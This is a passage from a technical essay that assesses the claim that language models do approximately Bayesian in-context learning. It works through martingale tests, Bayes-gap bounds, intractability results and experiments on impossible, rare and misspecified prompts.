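| Sentences about patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

Another check measured uncertainty by comparing estimates from different continuations of the prompt. If a model is Bayesian, these estimates should become more alike at a known rate as the prompt includes more coin flips. The estimates from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 converged too slowly, while those from Mistral and GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins.

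The long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. According to the paper, a small chance of going wrong at each step builds up. A model with a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step will do so in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of those of 100. An almost perfect Bayesian predictor could therefore fail on long continuations, so failures on short ones are stronger evidence.

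### What a failure refutes

When a model samples from its own forecasts, part of the test is guaranteed to succeed. By the rules of probability, its current forecast for the hundredth flip from now equals the average of the forecasts it would make for that flip after sampling the first 99. The test can therefore fail only if the model assigns later observations a different distribution from the next one.

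Some Bayesians would expect that, as the gambler's two flips showed. As a more reasonable example, suppose a forecaster is sure that the current coin has a bias of 0.7, but thinks that before each flip after the next there is a 1% chance that someone permanently replaces it with a fair coin. The forecast for the next flip is 0.7, but for the hundredth it is only 0.57. So a failure refutes exchangeability, and with it any prior under which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it doesn't refute Bayesian inference over some richer set of tasks. *Elicitation without Backpropagation (2026)* likewise applies de Finetti's theorem to a transformer only if its outputs are exchangeable, and treats independent draws as a special case of a broader Markov family.

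That reply creates a problem for defenders of the account, because the prompts stated that the draws were independent, and many Bayesian theories of in-context learning, including Xie and colleagues' theorem, assume that a prompt's examples are independent given the task. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* treats exchangeability as an assumption about the data within a task, not about the network. On that view, a network that fails the test on independent data has not fully learned how such data behave. A defender who appeals instead to a prior with changing tasks should specify how often the tasks change and test that rate on other prompts, because otherwise the appeal only accommodates the failure after the fact.

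Passing the test would not favour the Bayesian account over averaging either, although failing it can rule out a prior over coins. Suppose a predictor moves its forecast 20% of the way towards each new flip. From 0.6, a head takes it to 0.68 and a tail to 0.48, so its expected next forecast is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.48, which is still 0.6. This predictor always has the martingale property, but it is a recency-weighted average and so is not exchangeable.

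### Newer tests

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt began with five answers the model had given when asked normally. Fine-tuning the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones also reduced the drift.

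Kim and colleagues interpret the stable phase as a coherent belief that the model takes some time to reach. But without the starting answers, the probabilities that Llama settled on gave an accuracy of only 50% on the commonsense benchmark, compared with 78% when it was asked directly. If those probabilities are its real belief, the model was more accurate before it reached them. Copying is a simpler explanation. A model that repeats each answer in proportion to how often it has already appeared will also settle down, because one more answer hardly changes the proportions in a long list. Kim and colleagues say that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

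*Martingale Score (2025)* adapts the test to beliefs that change during written reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will move. A Bayesian's initial belief should not, because it should already account for any predictable change. This version does not require exchangeable data, so the defence based on changing tasks does not apply.

There is also evidence that models can learn from training data whether order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour (2026)* tested language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and shuffled the earlier trials in each prompt 50 times. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carried no information. Shuffling hardly changed the models' forecasts. In another, people chose between rewards at different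 times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the forecasts in this experiment. The Bayesian account predicts both results if training has taught the models how each experiment works, though a model that ignored the earlier trials would also make the same odd-one-out forecasts after shuffling.

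## What "approximately Bayesian" means for a finite model

Even the closest matches in these tests were inexact. We should not expect a finite network with finite training to reach the optimum, so the claim about behaviour is always that a model is approximately Bayesian. How much that tells us depends on how we measure its distance from the optimum and which prompts we average over.

### Close on average

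The Bayes gap averages over prompts from the pretraining mixture. Write g(c) for the KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the model's forecast after prompt c. If the gap is at most e, then

Σ p(c) g(c) ≤ e, summed over all prompts c.

No g(c) is negative, so the prompts in any set S also contribute at most e to this sum. If S has total probability d, dividing by d gives

average of g(c) within S ≤ e/d.

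If the gap is 0.01 bits and a set of prompts has a total probability of one in a million, the average divergence within that set can be at most 10,000 bits. This limit is too loose to be useful, because even a forecast spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens diverges from the correct one by at most 16.6 bits. A model could therefore guess uniformly on every prompt in the set and add less than 0.00002 bits to its gap.

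If the average gap is 0.01 bits, at most 1% of prompts can have a divergence of 1 bit or more. But all the prompts we care about could be in that 1%.

Suppose a model in the two-coin example makes the exact Bayesian forecast after every string of 20 flips except 20 heads, after which it gives another head a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.67. That forecast diverges from the Bayesian one by 3.5 bits. Only about one training sequence in 6,650 starts with 20 heads, so the mistake adds 0.0005 bits to the gap at that length.

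A model can have a small gap without using the whole prompt. In a hidden Markov model with s states, the past of a sequence carries at most log₂ s bits of information about its future. If the model's statistics do not change over time, a predictor that uses the true source distribution but only the last t tokens loses at most log₂ s / (t + 1) bits per token compared with one that uses the entire past. A mixture of five such models with 100 states each, like the one behind GINC, is equivalent to a single model with 500 states. A predictor with a 100-token window would then lose less than 0.09 bits per token, even though the window would cover only about the last nine examples in a prompt of 64 ten-token examples.

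*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) uses a similar approximation for unknown hidden Markov models. Its window grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, yet the expected KL divergence shrinks towards zero. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that, for some models with s states, the window must be at least a constant times log(s)/ε² to keep the rate of extra wrong guesses below ε.

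### The same loss, different accuracy

Every model's log loss on a given dataset includes the same entropy term, so the difference in loss between two models equals the difference in their Bayes gaps. Xie and colleagues report loss and in-context accuracy for their GINC networks, on prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each. The figures are averages over five training runs, with 95% intervals.

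| Vocabulary | Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 symbols | Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| 50 symbols | Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| 50 symbols | LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |
| 100 symbols | Transformer, 12 layers | 1.42 | 84.6% ± 3.0 |
| 100 symbols | Transformer, 16 layers | 1.43 | 88.7% ± 1.6 |
| 100 symbols | LSTM | 1.44 | 95.8% ± 1.5 |

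The intervals for the two transformers overlap, so the larger one's advantage could be chance. The LSTM's advantage in accuracy is much clearer. With 50 symbols, its accuracy was at least 11 points higher than either transformer's, although its loss was slightly higher too, which means a larger Bayes gap. The LSTM had 28 million parameters, compared with 85 and 115 million for the transformers.

The bound allows this because few-shot prompts, with their jumps between examples, are very improbable in the training distribution. Loss still matters when it differs a lot, as the four-layer transformer's much lower accuracy showed, but we can't predict from small differences which network will do better in context. We also can't determine from these accuracies which network was most Bayesian on the prompts, because that would require the exact posterior predictive for each prompt.

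### Dividing the error in two

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression, so they define the Bayes gap as an average squared difference instead of a KL divergence. For one prompt, let f be the true function's value at the new input, B its posterior mean and M the model's forecast. Averaging over the posterior,

E(f − M)² = E(f − B)² + (B − M)².

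The cross term vanishes because B is the mean of f. The first term on the right is the posterior variance, which no model can reduce without more examples. The second term, averaged over prompts, is the Bayes gap.

In the earlier regression with one example at x = 1 and y = 1.5, the posterior slope had a mean of 1.20 and a variance of 0.20. A model that copies the answer 1.5 has an expected squared error of 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29 at x = 1, and better training could remove only the 0.09.

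This identity holds for any predictor, so it is no evidence that a particular model is Bayesian. The substantive result is a bound on the gap. Wakayama and Suzuki prove it for a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. Apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network computes from each example, p is the number of examples per training prompt, N is the number of training prompts, D is one more than the number of input dimensions, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast varies with the examples. More features allow a finer approximation but need more data to fit. With the best choice of m, five input dimensions and α = 1, the main part of the bound falls as (pN)^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

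This result, unlike the claim about the optimum, describes how fast a trained network approaches it. But it assumes that training finds the best possible weights for its data, and it leaves the constant unspecified, so we cannot use it to calculate an actual model's gap. Wakayama and Suzuki have not extended the proof to ordinary attention, where the attention weights depend on the prompt.

They also prove that if the inputs shift while the tasks stay the same, the gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the shift. For prompts close to the training prompts, this can be a stronger guarantee than e/d. However, the constant of proportionality depends on how sharply the network's forecast can change with its input, so it may be very large.

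Wakayama and Suzuki ran their experiments on an ordinary GPT-2 architecture without position information. The tasks were a mixture of linear functions and functions that first apply a hyperbolic tangent to each input. The gap generally fell as training prompts became longer or more numerous. A curve based on the bound accounted for 91% of the variation. Curves based on only the number or only the length of the prompts accounted for 3% or less, though they had one fewer parameter. After 12.8 million training prompts, the gap was below 0.01.

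A harder mixture of three families shows why the measure matters. With little noise, the mean squared errors were:

| Examples in prompt | Transformer | Exact Bayes | Excess | Relative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 1.12 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.814 | 1.738 | 0.076 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.047 | 43% |

After five examples, the transformer was closest to the Bayesian predictor in absolute terms but furthest from it in relative terms. With noisier data, the relative excess error after five examples was only 7%. An average over prompt lengths would mostly reflect the first few examples, where the errors are largest.

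### Bayesian on average over orders

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer whose forecasts depend on the order of the data can still be nearly optimal on average over orders, with violations of the martingale property that shrink as (log n)/n after n observations. This is the July 2025 version of the work on example order discussed earlier, and its argument is largely different.

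Their evidence comes from GPT-3, which they tested on strings of 10 to 198 binary digits, each with equally many zeros and ones. They measured violations of the martingale property as the absolute change in the log probability of a digit when the model also sees the digit just before it. But the property requires only that upward and downward changes cancel on average, and absolute values can't cancel. A Bayesian predictor that is still learning would therefore also appear to violate it.

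We can calculate how large the apparent violation would be for a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. The table compares this violation with the curve Chlon and colleagues fitted to GPT-3 and with the range their theory predicts for typical models.

| String length | Predicted range | Curve fitted to GPT-3 | Exact Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

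By this measure, the exact Bayesian violates the martingale property more than GPT-3 does. The values for GPT-3 are also far below the predicted range. The (log n)/n curve fit much better than a 1/n curve, with an R² of 0.76 against less than 0.3, but this only describes how quickly GPT-3's forecasts settle. The theoretical upper limit is too loose to help, because with the paper's own typical values its coefficient is about 19,200, compared with a fitted value of 0.18.

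Chlon and colleagues also report that GPT-3 reached 99% of the best possible compression within 20 examples. On the balanced strings they describe, a predictor that always forecasts one half would reach 100% immediately, without learning anything. They also found that averaging forecasts over k random orders reduced their standard deviation roughly as 1/√k, but this is true of averages of independent samples whether or not the predictor is Bayesian.

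One of their theorems has a similar weakness. It states that a transformer's forecast after t coin flips is within a constant times 1/t of a Bayesian forecast. The raw frequency of heads also meets this bound, since it differs from the uniform-prior forecast by at most 1/(t + 2). Position information may well explain why models depart from exchangeability, but these experiments do not establish that GPT-3 is Bayesian on average. The later version's direct comparisons with a Bayesian forecast are better evidence.

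### When "approximately" explains something

A tolerance is informative only if it excludes some rival predictors. In the two-coin example, a tolerance of 0.1 after HHHT would admit both the raw-frequency predictor and the uniform-prior one, whose extra losses were 0.054 and 0.010. A tolerance of 0.005, chosen before the test, would exclude both. The units also matter, because a gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. The true distribution would then typically give a document of that length about 1,000 times the probability the model does.

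Setting a tolerance also requires a known posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that research on natural language cannot distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics because the true posterior is unknown.

If the account correctly explains why a model predicts as it does, the gap should also tend to shrink as the network gets larger and trains for longer, as Feder and Urbanke found with their hidden-code source. The evidence is less clear for pretrained models. In the later version of their paper, Chlon and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models with Bayesian linear regression. As the number of examples rose from 25 to 100, the 7-billion-parameter model's divergence fell from 0.388 to 0.131 bits and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 0.309 to 0.160. The larger model was closer after 25 examples but further away after 100. This does not refute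 the account, because the researchers chose the regression prior and nobody knows whether the training text implies it. But "approximately Bayesian" then only describes the models' forecasts, and the comparison gives no evidence that training is driving them towards this optimum.

The strongest support would come from predicting the remaining errors. For example, we can predict where a transformer that can register only the proportion of heads will depart from the Bayesian forecast. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a related hypothesis from Panwar and colleagues, that low-capacity transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent. If a small network took a few gradient steps from a fixed starting point, it should sometimes forecast values above 3 for the first coefficient on tasks where that coefficient is 3 or −3. Finding those errors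 would support the hypothesis better than finding a small average gap.

### If approximation is also intractable

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, points out that approximating a Bayesian calculation can be NP-hard, as many exact Bayesian calculations are. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The letter responds to a common defence of Bayesian models of human thought, which is that the mind only approximates these calculations.

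Finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations and a network of probabilistic dependencies, is NP-hard. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability exceeds any fixed threshold between 0 and 1. A language model's forecast requires a weighted average over such combinations instead of the single best one, but computing that average is no easier in general. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that posterior probabilities are intractable both to compute exactly and to approximate by sampling.

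The difficulty could arise in text if, for example, a document gave the product of two random 300-digit primes and then listed the primes. The writer would only need to multiply, but an ideal predictor would have to factor the product, which no publicly known method can do in practice. Any feasible model's log loss on the first prime would be nearly 1,000 bits higher than the ideal predictor's.

One reply is that such documents are rare. If they made up one in a million, they would add only about 0.001 bits per document to the average loss. A model can therefore still be Bayesian on average, even if it is very far from Bayesian on particular prompts.

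A better reply is that inference is easy for some families of tasks. For coin flips, the predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails. For GINC, exact inference takes about 10,000 multiplications per token for each of the five concepts. Kwisthout and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of restriction. But most of the close matches come from tasks on which the exact answer is easy to compute, since researchers need it for comparison. A small gap on those tasks gives little reason to expect a small gap on text whose structure makes inference hard.

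When Panwar and colleagues could not compute the exact forecast, they compared their transformers with a sampling method or, if sampling did not converge, with methods that earlier work had found to be nearly optimal. The transformers' errors agreed with those of the reference methods. This suggests that transformers can also approximate the forecast well on some families that lack an exact formula, though these comparisons cannot reveal an error that the transformer and the reference method share.

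Doing the hard work during training doesn't help much, because computer scientists also believe that no reasonably small networks can solve NP-hard problems on all inputs, however much computation goes into choosing their weights. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* mentions distributions that are easy to sample from although their probabilities are hard to compute. A language model cannot represent such a distribution exactly, because it has to output explicit probabilities for the next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of any whole sequence.

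In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij say that someone defending a claim of approximate Bayesian inference should define the approximation, identify which features of the problem are limited in practice, prove that these limits make the approximation tractable, and give evidence that the limits hold. An approximate answer could be nearly as probable as the best answer, resemble it, or come from a method that usually finds it. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another.

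In the worked example, a method samples possible states of the unobserved variables, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. If one of two explanations is best for 70% of the states, 58 samples are enough to identify it with 99% probability, but if it is best for only 50.1%, about 2.3 million are needed. Each sample also requires a calculation whose number of steps grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how far the dependencies between variables are from being local. With 100 two-valued variables, the calculation takes roughly 3,200 steps at a treewidth of 5 and 10¹⁷ at a treewidth of 50. Nobody has shown that the latent structure of ordinary text has low treewidth and produces clear majorities.

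The objection also implies that a model's forecasts should be furthest from the Bayesian ones where inference is hardest. But the gap can also be large where inference is easy, if the model fails to learn it. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) trained transformers on strings of ten bits whose label depended on whether exactly one of two hidden positions contained a 1. There are only 45 possible pairs of positions, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a Bayesian predictor would almost always identify the right pair within ten examples. The prompts contained more than 100 examples, yet the transformers made no apparent progress during training.

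## Prompts that the training distribution makes almost impossible

A small Bayes gap guarantees little about prompts that almost never occur in training. Yet people give language models such prompts all the time, including ordinary few-shot prompts with their jumps between examples. Three kinds of unusual prompt raise different problems for the Bayesian account:

- **Impossible prompts** have probability zero under the training distribution. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the prompt, so the posterior is undefined.
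- **Rare prompts** have a tiny but positive probability. The posterior exists, but a model that ignores it loses almost nothing in training.
- **Misspecified prompts** come from a source that the prior leaves out. The posterior exists, but it can predict badly however long the prompt gets.

A prompt can be both rare and misspecified, and misspecified prompts tend to become rare as they get longer. In 100 flips, a fair coin has about a 73% chance of landing heads 45 to 55 times, while the two-coin mixture has only about a 1% chance of producing such a sequence. In 1,000 flips, the fair coin has a 99.9% chance of landing heads 450 to 550 times, while the mixture's chance is less than one in ten trillion.

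### Impossible prompts

Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aaabbb. The latent task is the number of a's. Every training string follows two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, so every latent task gives it probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. A model can still obey the counting rule by adding two b's.

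Errors after a prompt that is impossible under the training distribution add nothing to the training loss, so two models with the same loss can complete abaa in entirely different ways.

Of the 256 possible eight-letter strings, 251 have no valid completion, and the team tested the networks on all 251. Over 20 training runs, the networks made the counts match on an average of 43.7% of these prompts, with individual runs ranging from 34% to 63%. Untrained networks never did. The team then trained two more versions with an extra loss term on impossible prompts, one using completions that left the counts unequal and the other using completions that made them equal.

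| Training | Loss on ordinary strings | Impossible prompts completed with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unequal completions added | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With equal completions added | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ slightly, but far too little to account for a range from 0 to 83%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. These can come from the architecture or the training procedure.

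Architecture does make a difference. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, compared five architectures on six artificial languages. On the same a-and-b language, transformers kept the counting rule on 65.7% of impossible prompts. The figure was 37.6% for LSTMs, 43.8% for a newer variant called xLSTM, and 29.6% for Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Choosing every token at random would have given 15.4%. All four kept the rules almost perfectly on possible prompts, and the transformers had the highest test loss of the four, by a small margin. (The team reported the highest accuracy reached during training, which may be part of the reason why its figure for transformers is above 43.7%.)

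Transformers did not do best on every language. When the training strings were b's followed by an even number of a's, LSTMs kept the number of a's even for every impossible prompt, while transformers did so for only 7%. But transformers succeeded on only 16% of possible prompts, so they had not learned the rule.

In a simpler experiment, Müller and colleagues, who also ran the step-function experiment, trained 100 small networks to output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. The networks differed only in their random seeds, but they disagreed widely about inputs in between. When the team added a little random noise to the training inputs, which made intermediate values possible, the networks' answers became much more consistent.

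Strictly impossible prompts may not exist for models trained on web text, where typing errors and random strings are common. Reizinger and colleagues therefore consider prompts with tiny probability a more realistic case than prompts with zero probability.

### Rare prompts

Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly. Reizinger and colleagues prove that an almost exact fit is not enough. Let p be a training distribution for which the theorem holds. However small a KL divergence we allow, once the prompts have enough examples, there is a distribution q within that divergence of p that gives the wrong top answer. The construction has three steps:

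1. Start with a copy of p.
2. Pick out the strings that have the form of a few-shot prompt, with n examples of equal length separated by delimiters, followed by a test input.
3. After these strings only, move probability from the most likely answer to the second most likely, until the second is slightly ahead.

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 under p, and q changes them to 0.44 and 0.46. The top answer under q is wrong, and the divergence after that prompt is 0.229 bits. Its contribution to the total divergence is 0.229 bits multiplied by the probability that a training document has this form. Such a document needs a delimiter at each of n fixed places. If the chance of each is at most 1 in 10, prompts with ten examples have a total probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, and the change adds less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits to the total divergence.

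This is an extreme case of the e/d bound. The proposition covers one prompt length at a time, but it extends easily to all longer prompts. Changing the answers after those prompts as well adds a series of rapidly shrinking increases to the training loss, so a single model could be nearly perfect in training and wrong on every long few-shot prompt. Prompts with few examples are safer because they are more probable, so errors on them raise the training loss more.

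The proposition shows that a model can have low loss without learning in context, but not that training ever produces such a model. The distribution q matches p except in a peculiar case that nothing would lead a network to learn. Reizinger and colleagues note that even small transformers with only near-optimal loss learn in context, which they again attribute to inductive biases.

Müller and colleagues trained a network on functions with a single step up or down, then gave it increasingly improbable prompts, whose data looked less and less like such a function. On fairly probable data, its predictions were close to the posterior predictive. On improbable data, it switched to roughly copying the nearest example, even though the posterior was still defined. The proposition allows this kind of departure, although copying the nearest example is a sensible fallback rather than a perverse one.

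Theory can offer guarantees for tasks that are only moderately unusual. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a result of this kind, in which pretraining on a suitable prior gives the best possible learning rates for every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared distance of that prior. For a test distribution r and a prior π, the distance is

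χ² = Σ r(θ)² / π(θ) − 1, summed over all tasks θ.

If all test prompts come from a task with a prior probability of 1%, the distance is 99. If the task is missing from the prior, the distance is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Misspecified prompts

*A Research Question* asks what happens when a model trained on the two-coin mixture reads flips of a fair coin. After 55 heads and 45 tails, a surplus of ten heads, the odds on the heads-heavy coin are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The exact Bayesian forecast of heads is then 0.666. Once the predictor has settled on either coin, its expected log loss on a fair flip, in bits, is

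½ log₂ (3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085.

A forecast of one half would have a log loss of only 1 bit. The two-coin model makes that forecast before the first flip, when equal weights on the two coins give exactly 0.5, but moves away from it as it updates on the data.

| Surplus of heads | Odds on the heads-heavy coin | Forecast of heads | Extra loss on a fair flip, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
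| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.647 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.666 | 0.085 |

The problem gets worse with more flips. The typical surplus of heads or tails grows as the square root of the number of flips, so it is about 10 after 100 flips and 100 after 10,000. A surplus of 100 puts the odds at around 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of one coin. Because the coins are equally far from fair, the odds never settle permanently on either one. Whenever the surplus changes sign and grows again, the predictor switches from near certainty about one coin to near certainty about the other.

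Usually one component of the prior is closest to the true source in KL divergence, and the posterior settles on it. Müller and colleagues give an example with two coins that land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.6. If the flips are actually fair, the KL divergence is 0.126 bits per flip for the first coin and 0.029 for the second, so the odds on the second grow by about 7% per flip on average. A weight of 1/3 on the first coin and 2/3 on the second would give the correct forecast of 0.5. The average forecast comes close to this after a few flips, but then drifts towards 0.6.

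Bayes' rule weights each component by how well it explains all the data on its own, not by how well the weighted average predicts. With step functions, for example, an average of one step up and one step down can reproduce a bump exactly, but each step alone is badly wrong about part of the data. The posterior therefore favours flatter functions as a compromise, even with more data.

The two-coin predictor does badly because its prior is narrow, and a Bayesian predictor with a broader prior can avoid the problem. Under a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the forecast after 55 heads and 45 tails is 0.549, and the extra loss is only 0.007 bits. *Universal priors* proves a similar result for a harder problem. Each observation is a random count with its own average rate, drawn from an unknown distribution, and the task is to estimate all the rates. If the training prior puts enough probability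 near every possible distribution of rates, the Bayesian predictor's excess error after n observations falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, whatever the true distribution is.

### What trained networks do

The posterior sometimes closely predicts how trained networks behave on unfamiliar data. Müller and colleagues trained a network on sine waves that differed only in how far they were shifted sideways, then gave it data from a wave with a different frequency. The network predicted a nearly flat line, as the posterior does, because many shifts fit the data about equally well and their peaks and troughs cancel out.

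Another network was trained only on straight sloping lines and level waves, but it predicted a sloping wave when the data fit one. The average of a line and a wave is a sloping wave, so this too follows from the posterior. Earlier researchers had doubted that networks could combine families of functions in this way. More training brought the network closer to the exact posterior, though with diminishing returns.

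Other networks have followed the Bayesian predictor when it was wrong. Feder and Urbanke's transformer reproduced the predictor's lasting error on shuffled labels to within about 0.01 bits. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* also reports that Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to approximate posteriors in several statistical models, and these often stayed close to the Bayesian reference on datasets unlike those in training.

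But Müller and colleagues' network stopped following the posterior when they gave it more points from a sloping wave. The exact posterior became confident in a wrong answer, as the two-coin predictor does, while the network still predicted a sloping wave. Prompt length does not explain the difference, because the prompts were no longer than those in training. Müller and colleagues correctly call this an error of approximation, but it made the network's predictions better than the exact Bayesian ones.

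Ujváry and colleagues report the same tendency in small-scale experiments designed to test it. Their transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture. They compare this with tempered inference, in which each observation counts for less than Bayes' rule says it should. Formally, the likelihood is raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(θ) p(prompt | θ)^α.

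With α = 0.1, the odds after 55 heads and 45 tails are only 2 to 1. The forecast is 0.556, and the extra loss on a fair flip is 0.009 bits instead of 0.085. But tempering slows learning when the prior is right. If one of the two coins produced the flips, the tempered predictor would need ten times as many flips to reach the same odds.

*Universal priors* derives tempering from the architecture for prompts longer than any in training. If a transformer has no information about position and every position can attend to the whole sequence, its output depends only on the proportions of different inputs. When such a transformer has trained only on prompts of 100 flips and then receives 550 heads and 450 tails, it responds as it would to 55 heads and 45 tails. The odds are 2¹⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰, which is tempered inference with α = 0.1. In general, α is the training length divided by the test length.

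The team tested this prediction by training transformers at several lengths, running them on longer inputs, and comparing their outputs with those of tempered predictors for different values of α. The best-matching α was always near the predicted value.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) also trace behaviour on prompts of unfamiliar length to the architecture. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, they find that, for Gaussian processes, normalisation and the number of attention layers largely determine how well a transformer handles prompts with more examples than it saw in training. Neither result explains why the network in the sloping-wave experiment departed from the posterior on prompts of a familiar length, so such departures may have more than one cause.

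The other main finding Ujváry and colleagues report is that transformers can combine rules in new ways even on impossible prompts, where the posterior is undefined. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a related workshop paper, reports the same result and suggests that transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture. This would explain how a network can apply a counting rule to a string that no training task could have produced. It remains a hypothesis, and a network with a fully general counting algorithm should have succeeded on far more than 43.7% of Reizinger and colleagues' prompts.

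### Inductive bias as another prior

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that these networks are still Bayesian, but with a different prior. Architecture and training favour some solutions over others, and a prior can represent that preference. Reizinger and colleagues describe inductive biases as "akin to a prior distribution over models". Gupta and colleagues similarly attribute most of the deviations they found in language models given coin flips to miscalibrated priors rather than faulty updating.

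For any rare or misspecified prompt, some prior will always fit the network's forecasts, as one did for the gambler. The reply is therefore informative only if a single prior, fixed in advance, explains the network's forecasts on many different prompts.

Suppose we add a fair coin to the two-coin prior with probability 1 in 1,000. On training data, this raises the total loss by at most 0.0014 bits per sequence, however long the sequence is. On fair flips, the new predictor's total loss is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, higher than that of a predictor that always gives heads probability 1/2. The original predictor's excess averages about 73 bits over 1,000 flips. Training can therefore hardly distinguish between two priors that lead to very different predictions on a long misspecified prompt.

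A third coin and tempering both protect a predictor from settling on the wrong coin, but they lead to different forecasts:

| Predictor | Forecast after 55 heads in 100 flips | Forecast after 210 heads in 400 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two coins, exact Bayes | 0.666 | 0.667 |
| Two coins, tempered with α = 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| Two coins plus a fair coin at 1 in 1,000 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Uniform prior on the bias | 0.549 | 0.525 |

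The predictor with a third coin starts out almost as wrong as the original and then recovers. The tempered predictor does well at first and gets worse as the surplus of heads grows. Any number of priors could fit a forecast after 100 flips, but the change in the forecast between 100 and 400 flips would rule out many of them.

The predictive Monte Carlo method used by Aswadi and colleagues is another test. After the 400-flip prompt, nearly all long continuations from a network with the third coin in its prior should be about half heads, while a network with only the two original coins should produce about two thirds heads. Tempered forecasts are not exchangeable, so their continuations need not correspond to any posterior over coins.

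Impossible prompts require a different kind of prior. If the training distribution is the model of the data, no reweighting of its tasks can give abaa a positive probability. Mészáros and colleagues therefore put the prior on complete predictors, each of which specifies a forecast after every prompt, including impossible ones. The training data D determine the weights, and the forecast is

p(next | prompt, D) = Σ P(i | D) pᵢ(next | prompt), summed over all computable predictors i.

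As in Wurgaft and colleagues' theory, these weights stay fixed while the predictor processes the prompt, and the prior favours simplicity. Here, each extra bit in a predictor's program halves its prior probability.

For example, one program might always add letters until the counts match. Another might do the same but stop at once if an a has followed a b. The two agree on every training string, so no amount of training data changes the odds between them. If the second program is 10 bits longer, the odds remain 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first. The ideal predictor would therefore keep the counting rule on impossible prompts solely because of the prior.

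This gives a reason for extrapolating simple rules, but it does not fit the measurements well. A model that settled on the first program would match the counts on every impossible prompt, but the measured rates were 43.7% and 65.7%. A prior based on program length is also the same for every architecture, yet transformers and Mamba behaved differently after learning the same language almost perfectly. Mészáros and colleagues present their predictor as an ideal that no computer could calculate. As evidence that transformers share its bias toward simplicity, they report that one network learned the rule about order before the counting rule, which fits their argument that the rule about order is simpler.

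*Exploring a Bayesian View on Compositional and Counterfactual Generalization* adds a prior over a causal model of the world, which makes it possible to assess how plausible an unseen combination is. Here too, the prior contains information that the training distribution does not supply.

Ujváry and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply, concluding that no form of generalised Bayesian inference "using only the training data" can explain the behaviour they observed. A defender who adds a prior from the architecture can accept that conclusion, but gives up part of the original account, which explained in-context learning by the latent tasks in the training data. The training data don't constrain the forecast for an impossible prompt, so the explanation has to come from the network and how it was trained.

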